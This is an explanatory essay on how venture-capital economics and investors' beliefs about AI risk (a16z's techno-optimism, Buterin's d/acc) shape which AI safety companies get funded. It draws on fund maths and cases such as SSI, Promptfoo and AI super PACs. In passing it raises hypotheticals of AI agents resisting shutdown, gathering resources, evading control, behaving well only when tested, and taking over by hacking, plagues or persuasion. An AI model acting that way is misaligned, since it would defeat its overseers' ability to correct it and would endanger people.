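# How Venture Capital Theses About AI Risk Steer Which Safety Approaches Get Built

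## How venture funds choose companies, and what they can buy under the name of AI safety

Venture capital is money that investment firms put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Many of these companies fail, so the investors depend on the few that become very valuable. Some of this money now goes to companies that describe their work as AI safety. Some of them sell software that guards AI systems against attack, others test models before a customer relies on them, and others try to work out what happens inside a neural network.

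Venture investors disagree about where the danger from AI lies and what would reduce it. Techno-optimist funds believe that faster technical progress and open markets do more good than restraint, including for safety. Supporters of defensive acceleration (d/acc or def/acc) want to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that threaten them. Risk-focused funds include reducing serious harm from AI among their stated purposes. Do these beliefs change what companies build, or would fund size, customers' budgets and regulation produce much the same companies whoever invested?

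### Whose money it is

A venture fund is a pool of money with a fixed life. General partners, the professional investors who run it, choose the companies. Limited partners supply nearly all the cash. They include university endowments, charitable foundations, pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and rich families, according to an industry primer by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large American venture firm. Limited partners promise money at the start and hand it over when the general partners find a company to back and call for the cash.

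The general partners earn a yearly management fee based on the size of the fund, plus a share of any profit (carried interest, or carry). *Five ways that fund economics differ between large and small VC funds* (Dowd, 2026) found that the median fund still charges a 2% fee and keeps 20% of profits. On a $50 million fund, that fee comes to $1 million a year, enough to pay a handful of people. On a $15 billion fund, it would come to $300 million a year, whether or not any of the companies succeed.

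Carry depends on the fund's success. In a16z's worked example, a $100 million fund receives $60 million from the sale of one company. If every other company in the fund has failed, there is no profit and the limited partners take the whole $60 million. If the other companies are still worth $140 million on paper, the fund has a $100 million profit on paper, and the general partners may take 20% of the cash, or $12 million. They must give it back if the other companies later lose that value.

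Most funds run for ten years, with two or three possible one-year extensions. The partners do most of their investing in the first five years, then look for exits, meaning the sale of a company to a larger one or its listing on a stock exchange. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2025) warns student founders that a fund in its eighth year may want a quick exit more than long-term growth. A safety company that takes money in the fund's fourth year therefore has about six years to be sold or listed.

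### Rounds and the SAFE

Companies raise money in rounds. Pre-seed money, often a few hundred thousand dollars, lets one or two founders build a prototype. A seed round, usually a few million, pays for a first real product. Series A investors want to see customers, and Series B investors want evidence that more money would bring in many more customers. AI companies can raise far more at each stage than was once typical. At each round the company issues new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own. This is called dilution. A fund that buys 12% at the seed stage, and invests nothing more while two later rounds each sell 18% of the company, ends up with about 8% (12% × 0.82 × 0.82).

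Nobody can say what a company is worth at the earliest stage, so investors often use a contract that postpones the valuation. Under a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, the investor pays now and receives shares at the next round that sets a price. Carolynn Levy created it in 2013 at Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and trains startups. Usually the two sides negotiate only the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money converts into shares. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* gives the example of a founder who wants to raise $1 million and is willing to sell 15% of the company, which means a cap of $1 million ÷ 0.15, or about $6.7 million. Y Combinator's *Post-Money Safe User Guide* explains that the Series A then dilutes SAFE holders along with everyone else.

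The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund uses the contract to invest in safety companies, and gives founders weekly office hours with Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator. According to its public listing, *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, it offers $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap. Under the current form of the contract, that buys 1% of a company, which two later rounds like those above would dilute to about 0.7%. If a larger firm then bought the company for $300 million, the stake would be worth about $2 million, twenty times the original investment.

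### Why fund size matters so much

Venture returns are very uneven. a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* reports that about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns in data from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner that has put money into hundreds of funds since 1985. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) surveyed almost nine hundred venture capitalists, who reported that roughly a quarter of their investments lost money and almost a tenth earned ten times the amount invested. The NYU institute's figure for losses is much higher, with 75% of startups failing to return their investors' capital, and the surveyed investors may have overstated their own success. Either way, partners have good reason to ask how big a company could get before they ask how likely it is to do modestly well.

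How large the exits must be depends on the fund. A $50 million fund that aims to return three times its money, the usual target, needs $150 million. If it owns 8% of each company at exit, those companies must fetch a total of about $1.9 billion ($150 million ÷ 0.08). Limited partners usually count their multiple after fees and carry, however. To leave them with $150 million after a 20% carry, the fund has to bring in $175 million, which raises the total exits needed to about $2.2 billion. Ten years of fees at 2% would also use up $10 million of the original $50 million, leaving $40 million to invest. Few funds return three times their investors' money after fees and carry. Carta's *Most Venture Funds Will Underperform Public Markets* shows that even the top quarter of funds passed that mark only briefly, and only among those that started in 2017.

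Still, one successful company could supply the whole $1.9 billion, as could four that each sell for a little under $500 million. Founder Collective's *$1B Funds Require Outcomes That Are Rarer Than You Think* counts about 450 exits above $1 billion among roughly 100,000 venture-backed companies started since 2000. Any single company is unlikely to have such an exit, but a fund of this size does not have to find one of the most valuable firms in the world.

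In January 2026, a16z announced that it had raised roughly $15 billion. All US venture firms together raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). By the same calculation as before, a16z would need to return three times $15 billion, or $45 billion, and at 10% ownership its companies' exits would have to total $450 billion. ACME's *The Myth of the VC Power Law* puts the exits of the entire US venture industry over a decade at almost $2 trillion, so companies in which a16z held a 10% stake would have to account for more than a fifth of that total.

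| Pool of money | Share owned at exit | Exit value needed for three times the money | What a $300 million sale brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 8% | $1.9 billion | $24 million (48% of the pool) |
| $1.7 billion | 10% | $51 billion | $30 million (1.8%) |
| $8.5 billion | 10% | $255 billion | $30 million (0.4%) |
| $15 billion | 10% | $450 billion | $30 million (0.2%) |

A company that makes software for testing AI models will probably be sold to another firm. The investors Gompers and colleagues surveyed sold roughly three-quarters of their successful companies this way. A $300 million sale would be a good result for the company and would return almost half of the small fund's capital, but the $15 billion pool would need 1,500 such sales to recover its capital.

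But a16z divides the $15 billion among several funds. *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) lists $1.7 billion for infrastructure, $1.7 billion for applications and $6.75 billion for the growth fund, which backs older companies. By September the growth fund had reached $8.5 billion, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Expanded Its Fifth Growth Fund to $8.5 Billion* (2026). So a16z can back security software companies from its smaller funds, and the pressure to own very large companies falls mainly on the growth fund.

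Walker (2025), in *VC Math Is Not Broken It's Just Not One Asset Class Anymore*, objects to this reasoning, arguing that limited partners in the largest funds do not all expect to triple their money. An institution with $1 billion to place would need forty relationships to spread it over $100 million funds at $25 million each, and even with very good judgement it might struggle to break even. This is a fair account of why institutions put money into the largest funds, but small exits are still not enough for a large fund with a lower target. A fund with 10% ownership needs $150 billion of exits just to return $15 billion, and Founder Collective finds only about a dozen companies in 25 years that have passed $100 billion. Founder Collective runs a small fund and has an interest in the argument, but its case here rests on a count of exits.

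The 10% is the weaker assumption, as Anthropic's case suggests. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives its value at the first day's close as $1.27 trillion. More than 400 venture firms had invested, and none held over 5%, according to PitchBook data in the Chinese report *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (凤凰网, 2026). *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) values the company at $1.6 trillion after its first week. Menlo and Lightspeed therefore each hold between 1.5% and 2% of the company, depending on the valuation.

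A fund that owns 2% of a company needs that company to be worth $2.25 trillion for its stake to be worth $45 billion. Large funds are therefore drawn to frontier laboratories partly because the laboratories can take very large investments. Lightspeed put more than $3 billion into Anthropic, and its stake is worth roughly eight times that on paper. Iconiq, another investment firm, put in more than $6 billion and holds a stake worth over $26 billion. A maker of interpretability tools (software for studying a neural network's internal workings) could not sensibly spend $3 billion. A small fund can afford to invest in such a company, but it can rarely buy a meaningful share of a laboratory once the laboratory is valued in the tens of billions.

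### What an investment thesis can change

After a small fund has used the arithmetic to rule out most companies, it still has hundreds to choose from. Its choice may then depend on its investment thesis, which is its stated account of where value will arise and which companies it will therefore back. A thesis can affect which founders the partners seek out, which pitches they accept, what they advise companies to become, and which later investors they bring in.

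Most of the evidence on how much each of these counts comes from the same survey of venture capitalists. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall 2019) summarises the later version of the work. The average firm screens 200 companies a year and invests in four. Investors find almost 30% of their deals by looking for companies themselves, and over 30% through professional networks. Only 10% come from company managers who get in touch unprompted. Investors' beliefs can therefore have a large influence on which companies they consider. A partner who thinks engineered pandemics are the main danger from AI will look in different places, and know different people, from one who thinks the main danger is overregulation.

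The evidence on how firms judge pitches gives less support to the idea that a thesis matters. When asked for the most important factor in choosing a company, 47% of firms named the management team and 37% named something about the business. Only 31% mentioned the industry as important at all, and the 2016 draft by Gompers and colleagues ranks fit with the fund among the lesser considerations. These answers suggest that an impressive founder matters more than a good match with the thesis. But if partners mostly see companies that they found themselves or heard about from friends, much of the matching has already happened by the time anyone rates a pitch. Some investors also have few calculations to weigh against their beliefs. Among early-stage investors, 31% do not forecast a company's cash flows and 17% use no quantitative measure of the deal. Partners can only guess whether a market for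 auditing AI agents will exist in 2032, and they have to base that guess on their picture of the future.

Venture investors also advise companies after investing in them. About 87% of firms say they give strategic guidance, and the average investor spends 18 hours of a 55-hour week with portfolio companies. Their influence can be as gentle as a suggestion to sell to banks before hospitals, but it can also be forceful. Investors bargain hard to keep control of the board, and Gornall cites earlier work by Baker and Gompers in which only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public.

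Introductions to later investors are nearly as common, at 72%, and those from a very small fund may be worth more than its money. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund promises its companies introductions to AI-focused venture firms, institutional investors and corporate partners. But introductions can also work against a fund that cares about risk. A fund that owns 1% of a company has little formal power, and the Series A investor it introduces will probably own far more and may take a board seat. If that investor has no interest in safety, the fund has helped someone with a different thesis gain influence over the company.

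An older study by Sorensen, which Gornall cites, attributes about 60% of the difference venture capitalists make to finding and choosing companies and 40% to what they do afterwards. If the split is similar for safety companies, a fund's beliefs would have most of their effect through its choice of founders. This is very uncertain, because Gornall's survey predates the AI boom, the investors in it are describing themselves, and the split concerns financial returns. Most of the investors surveyed also think their limited partners care chiefly about absolute returns, so a fund with a thesis about danger also has to explain how it will make a profit.

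### Five kinds of safety work, and who would pay

"AI safety" covers work with very different customers, and some with none.

| Kind of work | What it covers | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Products that protect AI systems from attack or misuse, or protect organisations from attacks that use AI | Corporate security departments, from budgets they already have |
| AI assurance | Testing, auditing, monitoring, certification and insurance that give others grounds to trust a system | Developers and users of AI who must satisfy a regulator, an insurer or a large client |
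| Alignment tooling | Products meant to find out or change what a model is trying to do, such as interpretability tools | Frontier laboratories and the fairly few companies that train or adapt their own models |
| Basic alignment research | Study of how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their makers intend | Philanthropists, governments, and laboratories out of their own research budgets |
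| Neurotechnology | Devices and methods that record, stimulate or model the brain | Hospitals, health insurers, research agencies, armed forces and perhaps one day consumers |

These categories overlap. A company that attacks chatbots to find their weak points can sell the results to a bank as security and to the bank's insurer as assurance. Security middleware is software that filters, logs or blocks what passes between a company and the AI models it uses. It might stop a customer-service bot from leaking account numbers, and might also catch an AI agent doing something its owner never authorised. How well it does each depends a good deal on who is buying.

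Almost none of the customers in the right-hand column are paying to lower the chance of catastrophe for the world at large. The bank, for example, wants to avoid its own losses. Any protection for everyone else is a side effect of the product, so a venture fund can count on it only where it overlaps with what the customer already wants. That overlap is large in security and smaller in alignment tooling, where the likeliest buyers are a handful of laboratories that employ their own researchers and could build the tool themselves. In neurotechnology, the patient pays for a treatment, and any benefit for AI safety depends on a further argument about how brain research helps.

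The standard ten-year fund life is also a problem for neurotechnology. Josh Lerner, a Harvard Business School professor, argued in 2025 that it stifles technologies that take longer to pay off. In remarks published in *Long-term investors can help break VC's short-term trap*, he described the venture method as putting in a little money, seeing whether the technology works, and then putting in a lot more. This suits software but often not medical devices, where the expensive work comes before anyone knows whether the device will succeed. Since 2015, more than 3,500 US companies a year in software and in business and consumer products have received a first venture round, compared with 1,500 or fewer in fields such as biopharmaceuticals, medical devices and hardware. Lerner attributes this gap partly to fund length, but also to heavy regulation and thin margins.

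### Equity and grants

Venture funds buy shares in companies and make money only if those companies become more valuable. A grant-maker gives money away and owns nothing in return. For some safety work, the choice between the two affects only who owns the company. The founders of a startup that sells monitoring software would build the same thing with a $100,000 grant as with a $100,000 SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), but the SAFE would give the investor 1% of the company.

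The choice between grants and equity investment matters much more for basic alignment research. Suppose a small team finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. The best outcome overall is that the team publishes the method and every laboratory quickly adopts it. A grant-maker would welcome that, but a shareholder would have paid for a discovery that competitors can use for free, and so would have had good reason to press for secrecy, a patent or a narrower product. The drawback of grants is that the money doesn't come back, so a philanthropist has to find new funding each year, while a fund that sells a stake at a profit can invest again.

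The same institution can make grants and invest in venture funds. US foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, according to a16z's primer, and they invest the rest to sustain the endowment, partly through venture funds. A foundation might therefore give a grant to an alignment researcher while also being a limited partner in a fund that owns part of a frontier laboratory. Governments have traditionally paid for much of the work that is useful but hard to sell. Lerner called public money the backbone of such technology and worried about its withdrawal. In early 2025, the Trump administration ended about 700 grants from the National Institutes of Health, worth $1.8 billion.

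The safety impact of an equity investment or a grant depends on what would have happened without it. By that measure, a $100,000 cheque can matter more than a billion-dollar one. If any one of Anthropic's 400 or so venture investors had stayed out, another would very likely have bought the shares. But a pre-seed company with an unusual idea for auditing AI agents may find only one investor willing to consider it.

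## The case for techno-optimism: progress and markets make AI safe

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a16z with Ben Horowitz, set out the techno-optimist view in two essays. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) addresses five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extends the argument to technology in general, and argues that a decades-long campaign to demoralise society has gone by names such as "existential risk". The term usually means the danger that something, such as AI, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

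The firm still promotes these ideas. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about the second essay. The firm takes a milder tone with Congress. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which a16z published in December 2025, calls the choice between innovation and safety false and asks for some new rules, including protections for children.

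### Delay costs lives

Andreessen argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, including health, income and the quality of decisions. Because AI makes more intelligence available, it could prevent many deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. In his view, slowing AI down would therefore cause preventable deaths, which the Manifesto calls a form of murder.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk from AI. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year pause would lose a million lives. With about eight billion people alive, a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000 would save as many lives on average as it lost. The argument from delay therefore works only if the risk of extinction is close to zero or a pause would hardly reduce it, and Andreessen argues for both.

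He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. He also asks what observation could prove the worriers wrong. That is a fair question, but his point about life is weak. A chess program isn't alive either, and it still finds moves that beat its opponent. Even without feelings, an AI agent given the task of keeping a website running might resist being switched off because that would end the task. a16z's own roadmap suggests that a federal office could test models for the ability to evade human control, which would be pointless if loss of control were a category error.

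He argues that AI is too easy to make for a pause to work. Anyone can learn how from free courses and open-source code, he says, so only a world government watching every computer could stop its development. This is a good argument against a total ban but a weaker one against rules for frontier laboratories, whose data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

### Safety comes from use

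The Manifesto describes the market as a discovery machine. People closest to the buyer know things that no central planner can know, and sellers who fail to attract customers must learn from it or close. On this view, AI safety is a matter of engineering and repeated correction. A company releases a product, customers find its faults, and the company fixes them or loses business to a rival that does. Anyone writing rules in advance would have to guess what the faults will be.

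a16z's policy staff draw the practical conclusion. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, argue that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and the a16z roadmap would give enforcement agencies more money and technical experts to prosecute it. New laws should address marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. Casado (2024), a general partner at the firm, made the same case in Fortune, asking for policy based on evidence rather than "existential angst".

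This argument is convincing for ordinary faults. A customer-service bot that invents refund policies will cost its owner money within days, so the owner will want to fix it. But learning from use requires failures that people can see and survive. The first release of an engineered plague might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would also give customers little to complain about until late.

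### Concentrated control is the larger danger

Andreessen worries more about who will control AI than about AI itself. He borrows a comparison from the economics of regulation. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would benefit from rules that their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

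Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says it left those banks much larger. He similarly fears that whoever chooses the human values AI is aligned with will control what it may say, and he expects AI to become the control layer for everything. His worst case is the Chinese Communist Party having that control, so he wants American companies to build AI as fast as they can.

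Peter Thiel, who co-founded the large venture firm Founders Fund, has taken the worry about control further. In lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he warned that fear of AI and other catastrophes could persuade people to accept a world government, which he considers the greater threat.

a16z's version is about competition. The firm calls startups "Little Tech" and says that paperwork hurts them more than it hurts big companies. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* adds that uncertainty about future rules already discourages open-source releases and pushes developers towards Chinese models. The roadmap accepts some compulsory disclosure for the more powerful models: who built the model, when it came out, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the inputs, outputs and languages it handles, and its terms of use. None of this would tell a buyer whether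 anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

Big companies sometimes use regulation to keep out rivals, and a government that controlled the most capable AI could do enormous harm. But the bootlegger charge applies to a16z too, since its investments benefit from light rules. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who wrote critical notes in the margins of Andreessen's essay, emphasizes this. A financial motive doesn't make either side wrong, as Andreessen admits in saying the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. A bigger problem is that light regulation may not keep power dispersed. Andreessen relies on startups and open-source models to limit the power of large laboratories, but the largest venture funds, including his own, need a few enormous winners to earn their target returns.

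### AI is the best defence against AI

Andreessen agrees that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI. His answer is to enforce the laws that already forbid what they do and to use AI for defence. Security teams could use it to find weaknesses before attackers do, and biologists could use it against new diseases. Cryptographic signatures could show which videos are real. He wants governments to work on this with private companies rather than leave it all to the market.

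The a16z roadmap goes a step further, claiming that AI adds no net new risk in cybersecurity because it helps attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow, because AI can help one side more than the other. If attackers find flaws ten times faster and defenders repair them only three times faster, everyone is less safe. Defenders have some real advantages, such as the chance to check their own code before release, but they also have to protect hospitals full of old machines that nobody can update overnight. The delays may be worse in biology, because a vaccine needs trials and factories. The outcome depends on which abilities arrive first and how quickly people adopt them, and a policy of speeding up everything leaves that to chance.

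### Harm to people outside the deal

The main objection to this view is that markets don't price harm to outsiders. A buyer and a seller agree on a price that suits them both, but a third person hurt by the deal had no say in it. Economists call such harm an externality, and pollution is the usual example.

With AI the gap could be very large. Imagine a company worth $5 billion that makes a profit of $100 million a year from a model. Each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody uses the model for an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, ten times the profit, so the world would be better off without the product. But the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year and it will keep selling. Its investors have even less reason to stop it, since a venture fund can lose only the money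 it put in.

Techno-optimists reply that outsiders gain far more from technology than they lose. The Manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. If so, markets produce too little innovation, and restrictions make the shortage worse. Restrictions also harm people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment. The Manifesto's main example is nuclear power, which it says would have replaced dirtier energy if not for excessive caution.

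The point about victims of caution is a good one, and regulators often neglect it because nobody can name the people a delayed product would have saved. But the Nordhaus figure doesn't fully support Andreessen's argument. Much of the 98% goes to customers through lower prices, and customers are parties to the transaction rather than outsiders. The figure is also an average over many innovations, most of which could never have killed a million people. A technology can be good on average and still include a few products that nobody should sell.

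Another reply is that courts can make companies pay. The a16z roadmap would let states keep hearing claims for damages, and would have judges consider a defendant's good-faith safeguards. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms they could pay for. In the example above, a court could take the whole $5 billion and the victims would still be $995 billion short. Compulsory insurance or safety requirements before release could close some of that gap, but techno-optimists tend to resist such requirements.

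### What the view leads a fund to buy

A techno-optimist investor can still want safe products. The a16z roadmap says the firm's funds last 10 to 20 years, so a boom in insecure or misleading AI products followed by a bust would hurt the firm as well as the public. That gives it a reason to invest in companies that make AI more reliable. The argument about defence supports investing in security companies, and the argument about China supports investing in military technology.

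Anne Neuberger's *Technology is Security, for America and Her Allies* combines the last two. Neuberger worked at the National Security Agency and the White House before becoming an a16z partner. She wants America's allies to build on American technology, and says that the most innovative companies in defence, aerospace and cybersecurity need customers around the world. The roadmap also calls on the government to buy advanced AI defences, and to loosen the rules on checking models where those rules stop banks from using them. Both changes would expand the market for the kind of company a16z backs.

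Loss of control is mostly missing from this list. A fund that considers it a superstition won't look for companies that try to prevent it, though it may fund some of the same tools for other reasons. Promptfoo is an example. Its software sends a company's chatbot many hostile messages before launch to see whether it will leak private data or ignore its instructions. a16z led Promptfoo's $5 million seed round in July 2024 and joined an $18.4 million round a year later. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company. The investors had backed a security product that businesses wanted, and much the same method can show whether an AI agent will do things its owner never authorised. But OpenAI, a leading AI developer, now owns a tool that its customers used to test its models.

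LMArena received far more money for work further from safety. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to rank the models. In May 2025, a16z and the university's investment arm led a $100 million seed round that valued the company at $600 million. In January 2026, it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The rankings help buyers choose a model, which helps competition and perhaps reliability. But they are a poor guide to danger, because voters may prefer a confident answer to a correct one and cannot see what a model would do with access to a company's computers.

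### Why a16z paid for a laboratory founded on existential risk

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) fits the firm's stated beliefs least well. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build safe AI far more capable than people. The company said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to Inshorts' *OpenAI Co-founder Ilya's 3-month-old startup SSI raises $1 billion*. That September, when it had ten employees, SSI raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. ChainCatcher's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's safety AI startup SSI has raised $1 billion* (2024) lists a16z, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel and an investment partnership that Gross helped to run as investors.

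The investment has done very well on paper. The Wall Street Journal put SSI's 2025 valuation at about $30 billion, according to the Chinese report *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (智东西, 2026), which adds that the company still had no revenue. Gross left in June 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chipmaker took a substantial stake in July 2026, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might be close to showing its first product.

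a16z may see no contradiction between investing in SSI and co-founder Marc Andreessen's comparison of AI-risk believers to a cult. In its founding statement, SSI treats safety as an engineering problem and says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Andreessen could agree with nearly all of that. He mainly objects to people who want the law to slow AI down, and SSI raised money from investors without asking Congress for anything. The month a16z invested, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions from the developers of the largest models. Casado wrote that supporters of sensible regulation were relieved.

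But SSI doesn't fit the techno-optimist view that safety comes from use in a competitive market. In its founding statement, SSI promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure, and for at least two years it had no customers who could discover its mistakes.

More likely, a16z invested for ordinary venture capital reasons. Sutskever has one of the best records in the field, and SSI could absorb a very large investment and might grow big enough to matter to a giant fund. Sequoia and the others had published no manifesto against existential risk and still invested, so a16z's thesis seems to have made little difference either way. With these investors in the round, SSI would probably have raised its $1 billion without a16z. A pitch from a less famous team with the same fears and a plan to sell a modest auditing tool would have tested the firm's beliefs much more.

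### Money in elections

The firm's founders have also spent heavily to influence AI regulation. In August 2025, a16z and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million, as Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Their combined $50 million is ten times what Promptfoo raised in its seed round.

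A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. AI super PACs on both sides spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in 2026.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the industry became cautious. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election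 races. In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left.

This spending is poor evidence of what the founders believe, because someone who thought AI was dangerous but owned a lot of AI shares might also want lighter rules. The SSI investment is more informative, because the firm invested even though its stated beliefs gave it some reason not to. Still, the spending could affect which safety companies survive. If Congress overrode the states' AI laws and required no testing of its own, companies that sell audits and monitoring would lose customers who buy only because a law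 requires it.

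## The case for defensive acceleration: fund the technologies that protect

A month after Andreessen published the Manifesto, Vitalik Buterin answered it with *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, or record of transactions that thousands of computers keep jointly so that no bank or company controls it. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and delaying it does harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the right one.

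His main evidence is environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to protect it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate pushed engineers, companies and governments to work on them. In both cases newer technology helped repair the harm done by older technology, but only because people chose to develop it.

Those problems built up slowly, though, and an engineered virus might not leave decades for a response. Suppose that some time in the 2030s it becomes possible to design a lethal virus at home, and also to clean the air in every public building cheaply. The virus may infect a few hundred people if the clean air comes first, or most of the world if it comes second. In 2022, researchers at Oxford described this idea, that the order of inventions matters, as differential technology development. Buterin credits them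 and calls it d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

He also disagrees with Andreessen about AI, which he considers a new kind of mind and a possible cause of human extinction. He argues that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and protect itself, which could bring it into conflict with people, who use resources and might switch it off.

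### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and then divides each again.

| Kind of defence | What sets it apart | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Large objects and infrastructure | Missile defence, satellite internet, supplies that don't depend on long trade routes |
| Biological | Microscopic threats | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, rapid tests, vaccines |
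| Cyber | Digital attacks where people agree who the attacker is | Hardened operating systems, security chips in phones, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Information | Digital disputes where people may not agree | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. For example, a voter could prove she holds a valid passport without showing whose it is. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X, displays notes that people across the political spectrum approve.

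Few of these products work directly on AI models. They contribute to AI safety by blocking the routes an AI could use to take over. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) names three such routes: the AI could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. An investor who accepts this can count an air-filter company as an AI safety investment. Interpretability tools have no obvious place on the map, although Buterin supports work on making AI systems behave well.

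### Why decentralisation matters to Buterin

Buterin thinks that easily defended places can have freer governments. Switzerland's mountains helped it survive with weak central power, while the open steppes of Eurasia favoured conquerors. He hopes technology can provide similar protection to mountains. People with secure computers and clean air would have less need for a powerful protector, who might later turn on them.

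In his 2025 essay, Buterin describes the risks of giving up any one part of defensive acceleration. Decentralising technology without building defences makes attack easy, and a strongman can then take over by promising safety. People who want defence but trust a central authority to provide it forget that the authority may itself be the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. People who want to slow all technology down will lose ground to anyone who breaks the rules.

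He also asked his social media followers, in nine small polls, whether they would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or everyone wait ten years for it. The majority chose the delay every time. His followers don't represent the general public, but the results suggest that safety plans that put one trusted body in charge may be unpopular.

Decentralisation and defence can still conflict. Buterin notes that anyone can send a genetic sequence to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days. An obvious defence is to check every order against a list of dangerous pathogens, which requires somebody to keep the list and turn customers away. A fund that took decentralisation as seriously as defence would have to consider who controls the list before backing a company that did this, whereas a fund that cared only about defence would back it readily.

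### How his view has changed

The objection that Buterin found most convincing came from people who expect very capable AI within a few years. They argued that there would be time to build all these defences if such AI were fifty years away, but that with only a few years, someone must also slow the development of dangerous AI. In 2023 he had offered little on this beyond a general wish that people avoid risky forms of superintelligence, but by 2025 he had two proposals.

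One option is legal liability for users of AI, for the companies that build it or offer it as a service, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, such as a hospital that left its servers open to attack. Liability would give these owners a reason to buy defences, which would enlarge the market for the companies that make them.

If that proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could quietly exempt a military. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

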